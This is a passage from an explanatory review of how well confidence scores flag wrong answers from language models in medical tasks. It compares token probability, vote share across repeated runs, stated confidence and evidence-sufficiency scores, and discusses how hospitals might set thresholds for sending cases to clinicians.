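Testoni and Calixto extended the comparison to ten open models and 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. Each answer began with the letter of the chosen option and continued with text. To measure semantic entropy, they had each model answer each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen. Semantic entropy had the best overall combination of AUROC and calibration. When they repeated the test at temperature 1, its AUROC was 0.67 for Mistral-7B, 0.71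 for Mixtral-8x7B, and between 0.78 and 0.90 for the other eight models.

Disagreement between a model's answers sometimes predicted errors better in a less accurate model. In the same repeat, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 42% of questions correctly, and 0.85 for s1.1-32B, which answered 84% correctly. A larger share of the stronger model's errors may be ones it repeats in every run, which disagreement cannot detect.

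The results also varied between specialties. The table shows semantic entropy for GPT-4.1:

| Specialty | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 145 | 89% | 0.90 |
| Occupational therapy | 189 | 89% | 0.88 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Biomedical engineering | 143 | 89% | 0.81 |
| Infectious diseases | 145 | 89% | 0.76 |
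| Neurology | 145 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Gastroenterology | 145 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech and language pathology | 130 | 31% | 0.50 |

Accuracy hardly differs among the first ten specialties, so it can't explain why their AUROCs range from 0.71 to 0.95. Chance may explain part of the range. GPT-4.1 got only six or seven clinical psychology questions wrong and about 15 in cardiology, so a few different answers could change either specialty's AUROC considerably. In speech and language pathology, all the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Such low scores from models that do well in every other specialty may point to a fault in the questions or the answer key.

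The type of question also mattered. The medical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate of the ten open models on questions about procedures and operations (72%), but its semantic entropy was least informative and worst calibrated on those questions.

### Warning signs in the model's reasoning

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before or alongside the answer, and its form may show how difficult the question was. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. They used 40% of the questions to fit a simple formula that predicted from these counts whether an answer was correct, and tested it on the other 60%.

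| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | Calibration error, DeepSeek-R1-70B | Calibration error, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Reasoning counts | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy from ten runs | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the reasoning counts came close to semantic entropy, with an AUROC 0.04 lower. For s1.1-32B, their AUROC was 0.09 lower, and they did no better than the probability of the whole answer. The counts also helped DeepSeek-R1-70B more than s1.1-32B in the less common specialties.

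The reasoning counts had low calibration errors partly because their formula was fitted to how often each pattern was right on questions with known answers. The other scores had no such adjustment. A fair test of calibration would adjust all four scores on the same 40% of questions.

The formula also has to be fitted separately to each model. Longer reasoning went with more errors in both models, but the word "Wait" went with errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B and with correct answers in s1.1-32B, perhaps because it marked confusion in the first model and the correction of a mistake in the second. The method also requires access to the reasoning text, which Testoni and Calixto did not have for the OpenAI models.

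### When one letter is better than a vote

The strongest evidence for a single answer comes from Fazla and colleagues, who tested eight uncertainty methods on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The questions covered eight kinds of image, such as MRI scans and microscope slides, and offered two to five options. Letter probability was among the best methods by AUROC for 11 of the 12 models, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Results for five of the models follow:

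| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, letter probability | AUROC, average token probability | AUROC, vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Molmo-7B | 34% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Semantic entropy gave nearly the same AUROC as vote share for all 12 models. Letter probability had a higher AUROC than vote share for ten of them, but the AUROCs were mostly low. For MedGemma-27B and Molmo-7B, no method was much better than guessing.

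Letter probability was often badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.21 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 0.40 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.53 for MedGemma-27B. Vote share had a larger error than letter probability on 11 of the 12 models in Fazla and colleagues' table, although they write that agreement between runs is better calibrated.

This result seems to conflict with the one on written questions, where semantic entropy beat token probability. This is probably because the two studies calculated token probability differently. On the written questions, token probability covered the whole answer, including its explanation, while semantic entropy used only the chosen option. On the image questions, letter probability also used only the chosen option. Averaging over all the tokens instead lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 0.06, to about the same as that of vote share.

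When a model gives its letter straight away, a single run's letter probabilities directly provide what repeated runs estimate. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.62 and option C 0.38. At temperature 1, about 62% of a very large number of runs would choose B. An estimate of that share from ten runs would typically be off by about 0.15.

The sampling settings can also remove disagreement. In both studies, the models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If a model gives B a probability of 0.92, every run with the options in that order will choose B. The vote share will then be 1.0, the same as at a probability of 0.999. The letter probability still distinguishes the two cases.

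This advantage probably disappears if the model reasons before it chooses. Suppose the model writes a page of reasoning that favors embolism for the chest-pain patient. It will then almost certainly choose the letter for embolism, so the letter probability will be close to 1 however doubtful the case was at the start. In another run, the model may reason toward pneumonia and choose that letter with an equally high probability. Repeated runs would show this disagreement, but the letter probability from either run would not. Many newer models reason before they answer, so the image result may not apply to them.

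No method worked well on the types of questions the models answered least accurately. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of MRI questions correctly, and its uncertainty scores worked best on those questions. It correctly answered only 32% of questions about microscope slides of tissue and 34% of questions about endoscopy, and every score had an AUROC of about 0.6 or less on both types.

Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. A doctor who gives a model a list of diagnoses that leaves out the right one therefore can't rely on any of these scores to reveal the omission.

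The scores on the original question were more useful for predicting which right answers would change. When the team added the "none" option but kept the correct one, some right answers became wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, letter probability predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for vote share. When the team removed the correct option, these AUROCs fell to 0.63 and 0.56.

### When the patient's history is incomplete

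An exam question gives the model all its information at once. In a consultation, a patient may mention chest pain first and recent surgery ten minutes later, so a useful confidence score should be low until there is enough information to support a diagnosis.

Ren and colleagues tested this using 583 cases from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MediTOD (doctor-patient dialogues) and MedQA. They removed the answer options and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 a single sentence or exchange from each case (labelled 1%), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the case. At each level, the model named a diagnosis and the program computed the model's confidence. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more information.

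The team then used Pearson's correlation to check whether confidence rose with accuracy. This correlation is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Model and score | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, vote share | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1, vote share | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
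| Llama-3.1, semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1, perplexity (from one answer) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1, stated confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Stated confidence did much better than vote share on the synthetic patients and the dialogues. One reason may be that a model can make the same guess every time even when it has very little information. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who has mentioned only a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model trained on far more text about flu may answer flu in nearly every run, so vote share is high even though the patient has said too little to support a diagnosis.

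These correlations are weak evidence that stated confidence detects errors, because each one compares only six levels of information. A count of the sentences in the patient's history would also have a correlation with accuracy close to 1, but it could not help tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one when two histories were equally long.

AUROC is a better test of whether a score separates right from wrong diagnoses. By that measure, stated confidence and related methods did best on DDXPlus and MediTOD, but the consistency methods, which compare several runs, did best on MedQA. Token-based scores also varied between datasets. The entropy of Llama-3.1's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but only 0.50 on DDXPlus.

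The team's own method, MedConf, checks how much of the expected evidence for a diagnosis is present:

1. The model proposes a diagnosis from the information so far.
2. A search program finds 15 relevant passages in medical literature, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a level of importance.
3. The model marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has reported.
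4. The model gives a confidence from 0 to 100, with more weight on the important symptoms.

In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model proposes appendicitis. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is only 30. If sampled ten times, the model might have answered appendicitis every time. The list of missing symptoms also gives the doctor specific questions to ask, which a vote share doesn't.

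Ren and colleagues report that MedConf did better than existing methods for both models on all three sources. With Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus, its AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes methods no better than guessing, so MedConf's lead over the best of the 27 must be smaller. MedConf may give a low score to a correct diagnosis in a patient with unusual symptoms, because it compares the patient with a typical case of the disease.

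### Which comparisons are fair?

The methods differ in how much computing they use and in what information they receive:

| Method | Work for each case | Access and data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token or letter probability | One answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | One answer and a short second request | Text only |
| Reasoning counts | One answer with long reasoning | The reasoning text, and solved cases for training |
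| Vote share or discrete semantic entropy | Usually 10 to 20 answers | Text only; free-text answers also need clustering |
| MedConf | Several requests and a literature search | Text and a medical library |

On the image questions, Fazla and colleagues sampled ten responses for every method, so the comparison between letter probability and vote share was fair in the amount of computing used. Vote share did worse. However, they did not test letter probability from just one response. They also shuffled the options and repeated the questions, so a single answer in a single order might give a less reliable score.

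Testoni and Calixto compared scores from single answers with semantic entropy from ten, which is a fair test of whether the extra runs help. But the comparison does not show that disagreement accounts for the whole gain. The ten runs also presented the options in different orders, so semantic entropy could detect answers that depended on the order. Letter probability averaged over the same ten orders would have been a stronger baseline, but they did not include it.

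The MedConf comparison is the least fair, because MedConf uses 15 passages of medical literature that the other methods don't get. A fairer test would give the same passages to a model before asking for its stated confidence, and to each run before a vote. This would show whether checking symptoms one by one helps more than the passages alone.

The number of runs is also a poor measure of computation when models write answers of very different lengths. One run of a reasoning model may contain thousands of tokens, while ten runs of a model that replies with a single letter may contain a few dozen. A hospital whose service returns token probabilities can compare the methods with little computation on its own cases with known answers. It can run each case ten times, save the probability of the answer letter from the first run, and check whether the vote share across all ten runs has a higher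 AUROC than that probability.

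## When do repeated runs agree on a wrong answer?

Repeated runs agree on a wrong answer when the cause of the mistake is the same in every run. A wrong answer that a model gives in all or nearly all runs is a stable error, and its disagreement score is as low as that of a reliably correct answer. Stable errors are common. When five AI systems from 2026 each judged the same hospital cases three times, about half or more of their wrong verdicts came from cases where all three attempts gave the same wrong verdict.

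### Causes that every run shares

Suppose the chest-pain patient had a knee operation two weeks earlier, which makes a clot more likely, and the doctor leaves it out of the notes. The model may then answer pneumonia with a probability of 0.97. In a set of ten runs, there is about a 74% chance that all ten answer pneumonia, and in a set of 100, about 97 will. Using 100 runs instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the 0.97, but it can't reveal the operation, which is missing from every prompt.

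Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer because of an error learned in training, such as an outdated dose, or a misleading prompt. If the doctor's notes begin with "probable pneumonia", every run starts from that suggestion.

A finding missing from a patient's record can mislead many models at once. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 AI systems tools for searching de-identified hospital records and asked them audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. The systems could answer yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the evidence was medically ambiguous. In one case, the patient had liver disease, confusion and fluid in the abdomen. The record contained no test of the fluid to show whether it was infected, so the correct verdict was indeterminate for lack of data.

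Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, and 12 of those answered yes. Their stated confidence ranged from 78% to 100%. Seven claimed that infection had been ruled out, although there was no fluid result. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out the missing work-up but still answered no. Systems from several companies made this mistake, so a second model would probably have confirmed it.

Across all 750 cases, every system was biased toward definite verdicts. When the correct verdict was indeterminate, the systems gave a definite one in 21% to 55% of cases. They answered "indeterminate" in only 7% to 17% of cases that had a definite answer.

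The instructions given to a model can also cause it to repeat an error across runs. In *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, Davoudi, Romkes and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to compare the walking measurements of eight children with normal values. The model's answers were more than 90% consistent across three runs, but a gait expert's ratings of its knee rotation findings reached only 56% of the maximum score. The expert recommended adding a threshold for a clinically meaningful difference. Without one, the model may flag the same harmless difference of a few degrees in every run.

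The two surgeons gave even lower ratings to the model's answers about surgery on the tibialis anterior, a muscle at the front of the shin, at 31% and 25% of the maximum. These ratings measure agreement with experts, who also disagree with each other. Across all the surgical decisions, the two surgeons gave the same rating 79% of the time.

### High confidence in dangerous answers

Some wrong answers do more harm than others, and a useful warning score should be low for the harmful ones. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in radiology. The benchmark in their SaFE-Scale framework has 200 text-only multiple-choice questions. A radiologist examined each of the 865 answer options and labelled 289 as high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or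 major mismanagement.

The team tested 34 open models in March and April 2026, from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Most models answered each question 20 more times with sampling switched on, and the team calculated confidence from the spread of those answers, using an entropy score like the one in the ultrasound study. The score is 1 − *H*/ln(*n* + 1) for *n* options, where the extra 1 allows for invalid replies. On a four-option question, 20 identical answers give a confidence of 100%, a 19-to-1 split gives 88%, and an 18-to-2 split gives just under 80%. The corresponding vote shares are 100%, 95% and 90%.

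Each model answered every question under six conditions. In one, it saw only the question and its options. In the others, it also received extra text. Results for five conditions, averaged over the models, follow:

| Text added to the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Risky errors with confidence of at least 80% | Average confidence, correct answers | Average confidence, high-risk errors |
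|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| A radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 85.4% |
| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| A report from a multi-step literature search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as the model can read | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 91.6% | 81.4% |

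With no added text, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. That gap is small, but averages don't show how well a confidence score ranks answers, and the share of high-risk errors above a fixed threshold is more informative. About two-thirds of these errors had a confidence of at least 80%, so a clinician who reviewed only answers below 80% would miss most of them.

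More accurate models were also more confident in their wrong answers. Across models and conditions, this confidence rose by 0.4 percentage points for each extra percentage point of accuracy.

The radiologist's explanation made the largest difference, reducing high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The radiologist knew the correct answer, so this result is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. The models' average confidence in the remaining high-risk errors was still 85.4%. Adding one distracting sentence increased the number of high-risk errors and the models' average confidence in them. A misleading prompt would have this effect because every run receives the same sentence.

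The literature search is closer to what a hospital could use. A program searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and wrote one report per question, which was the same for every model. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but the rate of confident risky errors stayed at 8.0%, falling for 14 of the 34 models and rising for 18. If the report favours a wrong diagnosis, it pushes all 20 runs towards it. A simpler search that retrieved text in a single step had slightly lower accuracy, at 76.0%, but reduced confident risky errors to 5.7%.

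The risk labels are uncertain, because a second reader who labelled all the options independently agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. This hardly affects the finding that models are confident when wrong, because with no added text, average confidence was 86.8% on all wrong answers, almost the same as on high-risk errors.

The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. From the published counts, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of these errors when the models received no added text. More than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of these 15. On the worst, a diagnosis in paediatric neuroradiology, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. Such a result suggests that the models share a misconception or that the question's text leaves out something visible in the images.

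### What voting changed

Wind and colleagues also measured whether a majority vote could correct the errors. For eight models, they sampled 20 answers per question at temperature 0.7 (five for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three for DeepSeek-R1) and compared the vote with a single answer at temperature 0. With no added text, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%.

Even this small gain came mostly from the switch to sampling. Sampled answers were right 79.8% of the time on average, so voting added only 0.2 points. Voting could change very little because nearly all the runs agreed, with an average confidence of 96.7%. About three-quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after voting had a confidence of at least 80%.

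In this test, the models were prompted to reply with only the letter of an option, and those without built-in reasoning could write at most ten tokens. For those models, the majority vote was over bare letters, without the written reasoning that self-consistency was designed for. The experiment therefore shows that resampling letters barely helps, but not how much voting over reasoned answers would have helped.

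### Three attempts at the same case

In the main test of CliniCARE-Bench, systems typically made between 16 and 55 tool calls per case before giving a verdict, so two attempts at the same case could search different parts of a record. Chatrath and colleagues had five systems repeat 148 of the cases three times from the beginning.

| System | Average accuracy | All three attempts agree | All three agree on a wrong verdict | Wrong among the unanimous cases |
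|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 79.7% | 15.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.4% | 15.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 77.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 78.4% | 18.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 68.9% | 20.9% | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 13.5 of every 77 unanimous verdicts, or 18%. A hospital that accepted unanimous verdicts without review would have accepted a wrong one roughly one time in five.

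Disagreement was still a useful warning. When the three attempts differed, an individual verdict was right only 36% to 50% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 70% to 82% when they agreed. But 48% to 64% of the wrong verdicts came from cases where all three attempts agreed, so a rule that sent only disagreements to a clinician would have missed those errors.

Overall accuracy varied little between attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but a system could score 72% three times and miss different cases each time. The share of cases in which all three attempts gave the same wrong verdict is stronger evidence that the errors were stable. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems are "mostly *stably* wrong rather than randomly wrong". By the count above, that is true of four of the five systems, but not quite of GPT-5.5.

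Longer reasoning did not help either. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to high made it write 72% more text, but its accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 72.3%, a difference of one case.

These error rates are probably higher than in the full benchmark, because the 148 cases include extra ones with an indeterminate verdict, on which the systems did worst. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the reference verdicts, which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced by majority vote. Clinicians checked a sample of 70 verdicts and agreed with 64. Taking part in the vote may have favoured those three systems in the comparison.

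### Do different models make different mistakes?

The usual remedy for stable errors is to make the runs more varied, for example by asking several models. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent. All three would be wrong on 0.8% of questions (0.2³), and they would choose the same wrong option even less often.

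Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models by majority vote. With no added text, the results were as follows:

| Models in the group | Accuracy | High-risk errors | All three chose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
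| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 | 80.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, several times more often than independent errors would produce. The three Qwen3 models, which come from one developer and differ mainly in size, did so most often. But the group of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, trained by three different companies, came close at 7.0%. Nearly half of that group's wrong answers were unanimous. Even if its three models had also agreed on every question the group got right, about 8% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

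All four groups were more accurate than the average of the 34 models, but so were most of their members. On average, a group was slightly less accurate than its best member and made slightly more high-risk errors. A hospital that knows which model is best on its own cases would therefore gain little from adding two others to the vote.

Giving different models the same evidence can make them agree on the same wrong answer more often. When the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek group received text from the simpler Radiopaedia search, its accuracy rose to 87.0%, but the share of questions on which all three chose the same wrong option also rose, from 7.0% to 9.0%. For the three Qwen3 models, however, that share fell from 7.5% to 5.5%.

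Agreement between models from different companies looks more reliable in the reference verdicts for CliniCARE-Bench. Clinicians checked a sample of these verdicts and accepted all 46 on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had agreed. They accepted 18 of the 24 decided by a two-to-one vote, so the models had disagreed on all six verdicts that the clinicians rejected.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the three models had the full rules for deciding each case, but the 16 systems in the main test saw only the question. Detailed rules probably prevent many shared mistakes, such as treating a missing fluid test as a negative one. Second, the clinicians worked from the models' reports and did not search the records themselves. If all three models had missed the same laboratory result, the clinicians would probably have missed it too.

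A second model can expose a consistent error that only the first model makes, but it adds less when the two models share errors.

### Varying the prompt

Changing the prompt is a cheaper way to vary the runs, and it can expose errors that depend on wording. In the neonatal resuscitation study, for example, asking DeepSeek in both English and Chinese would have revealed its mistake about the flush volume. Shuffling the answer options, as Medprompt does, exposes answers that the model chose because of their position in the list. Neither method helps if the model gives the same wrong answer in every language and option order.

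Another approach is to give the model different roles. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, Martinez (2026) prompted one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer separately as a lung specialist, a cardiologist, a neurologist and a gastroenterologist. The temperature was 0 for these answers, so their differences came from the prompts.

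The method then checks each specialist's explanation for consistency:

1. The model writes four questions about factual claims in the explanation.
2. It answers them without seeing the explanation, and again with the explanation in view.
3. A program compares the two sets of answers by the words they share.
4. The program multiplies the specialist's stated confidence by the fraction of answers that match.

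If a specialist chooses embolism with a confidence of 0.9 and three of the four answers match, its score is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The program adds up the scores for each option and picks the option with the highest total. One specialist can therefore outvote two. If two choose embolism with scores of 0.40 and 0.30, for a total of 0.70, and one chooses pneumonia with 0.75, pneumonia wins.

Martinez tested the method on 250 questions each from MedQA and MedMCQA:

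| Method | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung specialist alone | 54.4% | 0.574 | 42.8% | 0.536 |
| Average of the four specialists, each alone | 57.2% | 0.555 | 44.7% | 0.553 |
| Four specialists, weighted vote, no check | 57.2% | 0.587 | 46.8% | 0.562 |
| Four specialists, weighted vote and check | 59.2% | 0.630 | 44.0% | 0.594 |

The reported gain of 4.8 points on MedQA is measured against the lung specialist, which was less accurate than the average specialist. Compared with that average, the full method gained 2.0 points on MedQA, or five questions, and lost 0.7 points on MedMCQA. Its AUROC was 0.63, which is higher than that of any simpler version in the table but still weak for detecting wrong answers.

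The method reduced the expected calibration error on MedQA from 0.355 to 0.091. Much of this improvement came from lowering the confidence values, which had averaged 0.90 although the model was right little more than half the time. After the change they averaged 0.57, close to the accuracy of 59%. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.57 would have produced an even smaller calibration error, about 0.02.

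The study also mostly used questions on which the four prompts had given different answers in a preliminary test, which limits what it can show about stable errors. This selection left out most questions on which all four prompts gave the same wrong answer, and those are the errors that varying the prompt fails to catch. The study did not compare the method with ordinary repeated sampling that used the same amount of computing.

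The consistency check can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. If the model wrongly treats a drug as safe in kidney disease, it will probably give the same answer whether or not it is shown its explanation, and the error will keep its high score. Martinez acknowledges this and proposes checking the claims against medical literature instead. The radiology results support looking for outside evidence, since the largest safety gain came from a correct explanation, but they also show that a faulty source can lead every run to a wrong answer.

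### Could training make runs more alike?

Many current models go through reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards preferred or correct answers, and this could make disagreement a weaker signal of uncertainty. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.6 before this stage and 0.95 after it. The chance that ten runs all give pneumonia rises from under 1% to 60%, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The stronger agreement would be justified if the model's accuracy rose equally, but if training raised the probability of the model's most likely answer on questions it still gets wrong, repeated runs would agree on more of its errors.

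The evidence for this is indirect. Martinez cites an earlier finding that, on general questions, the stated confidence of models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Repeated runs are draws from those same probabilities, so if the probabilities are too extreme, the runs will agree too often. Althoubi found that wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on, which also gives some support, though reasoning is different from reinforcement learning. A direct test would give the same clinical questions to one model before and after reinforcement learning and count how many of its errors recur in every run.

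## How does disagreement become a decision to call in a clinician?

A hospital turns a disagreement score into a decision by setting a threshold and sending every case that scores above it to a clinician. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 150 wrong, and the threshold flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. Clinicians review 260 cases, in which the model was wrong on 90 and correct on 170. The hospital accepts the other 740 answers (74% coverage), and 60 of them are wrong. Accuracy on the accepted answers is 91.9%, compared with 85% for the model alone. Reviewing 260 cases chosen at random would have caught about 39 errors.

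### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also sends more correct answers to review. The table compares the 260-case rule with three invented alternatives. Together, the four rules correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77, close to the better results in medical tests.

| Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Cases reviewed | Errors accepted | Coverage | Accepted accuracy |
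|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 128 | 90 | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| 60% | 20% | 260 | 60 | 74.0% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 40% | 460 | 30 | 54.0% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 60% | 645 | 15 | 35.5% | 95.8% |

Each additional error takes more reviews to find. Going from 128 to 260 reviews catches 30 more errors, or one for every 4.4 extra reviews. The next step takes 6.7 reviews per error, and the last takes about 12. A hospital willing to do ten extra reviews to prevent one error would stop at 460 reviews. The acceptable number depends on the harm an error could do, so the hospital might choose a lower threshold for chest pain than for a rash.

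Stable errors limit how many errors any threshold can catch. If all the runs agreed on the same wrong answer in half of the 150 errors, the hospital could catch at most the other 75 without reviewing every unanimous case. Only the first row of the table, which catches 60, would then be possible.

Using few runs also limits the choice of threshold. Five runs allow only five vote shares, from 0.2 to 1.0. If 700 of the 1,000 cases have a vote share of 1.0 and another 150 have 0.8, the hospital can review the 300 cases below 1.0 or the 150 below 0.8. To review 200, it needs a second score to choose among the cases tied at 0.8.

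A threshold that works for one confidence score may not work for another. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), which describes software that sends low-confidence answers to a clinician, reports how often the small model Qwen2.5-7B made harmful errors with a confidence of at least 0.8. On PubMedQA, the rate was 0.36 when confidence came from agreement between runs and 0.11 when the model stated its confidence. On MedQA, the two rates were almost equal, at about 0.26. A hospital therefore has to set its threshold on its own cases, with the score it plans to use.

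### Three levels of checking

In the November 2026 preprint *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues tested a complete review rule on consulting agents, which are models that question a patient, order tests and then submit a diagnosis. The team wanted a system that a hospital could run on its own computers, so they used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

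The study used records of past patients and published cases. In the three consultation cohorts, another copy of the model played the patient and answered from the record. The agent had to exchange at least three messages and request at least two tests before submitting a diagnosis, and it had at most ten rounds.

| Cohort | Cases | Task | Accuracy of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute care (MIRA-v2) | 551 | Consultation, seven common acute conditions | 84.0% |
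| Abdominal pain (CDM) | 599 | Consultation, four acute conditions | 81.5% |
| Cross-specialty (VivaBench) | 274 | Consultation, nine groups of specialties | 48.2% |
| Liver cancer | 181 | Reading a finished record, two types of cancer | 92.3% |

Before launch, the hospital assigns each type of case to one of three tiers, starting with the cheapest:

1. In the single-run tier, the agent sees each patient once. The hospital accepts the diagnosis if an evidence sufficiency score is high enough, and a clinician reviews the rest.
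2. In the five-run tier, the agent repeats the whole consultation five times. The hospital accepts the most common diagnosis if the five agree closely enough. If no two match, the case goes to a clinician.
3. In the full-deferral tier, clinicians review every case.

The evidence sufficiency score estimates whether the agent has collected enough evidence to support any diagnosis. A program gives the same model the history, examination findings and test results, without the agent's reasoning or proposed diagnosis. It then asks how sufficient the evidence is, with five possible answers from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The program reads the model's probability for each answer, rather than a written reply, and calculates a weighted average with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the probabilities were 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50, the score would be 0.82.

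The program also corrects for any bias the model has toward one of the five answers regardless of the evidence. It measures this bias by giving the model the same question with no evidence, then subtracts the result from the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities.

Reading the probabilities avoids the ties that stated confidence produces. When Qiu and colleagues asked the model to write its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, more than 60% of the acute cases received either 1.0 or 0.95. All 551 cases had different evidence sufficiency scores, so the hospital could set the threshold anywhere.

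### Where repeated runs helped

On the acute cases at 50% coverage, accuracy on accepted cases was 98.9% with the evidence sufficiency score from one run, the same as with five runs, compared with 89.8% for token probability. The score accepted 276 cases, of which the model got three wrong, and sent the other 275 to review, including 85 of the 88 errors. The seven conditions usually have distinctive findings, which probably explains why the model rarely misread the evidence once it had enough.

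On the abdominal pain cases, five runs did better than the evidence sufficiency score. At 50% coverage, five runs made three errors among 300 accepted cases (99.0% accuracy), while the score made ten (96.7%). One patient had acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The ultrasound showed gallstones and a little fluid around the gallbladder, but its wall wasn't thickened and pressing on it caused no pain. All five runs obtained this ultrasound result. The first diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation, and the other four correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis.

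The first run had an evidence sufficiency score of 0.853, so the single-run tier accepted its wrong diagnosis. The score was high because the evidence was nearly complete, but the model's interpretation of that evidence varied between runs. The score doesn't take the diagnosis into account, so it can't detect an error of interpretation. Repeating the consultation reveals the error, and the vote corrects it here because most runs were right.

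### Where repeated runs failed

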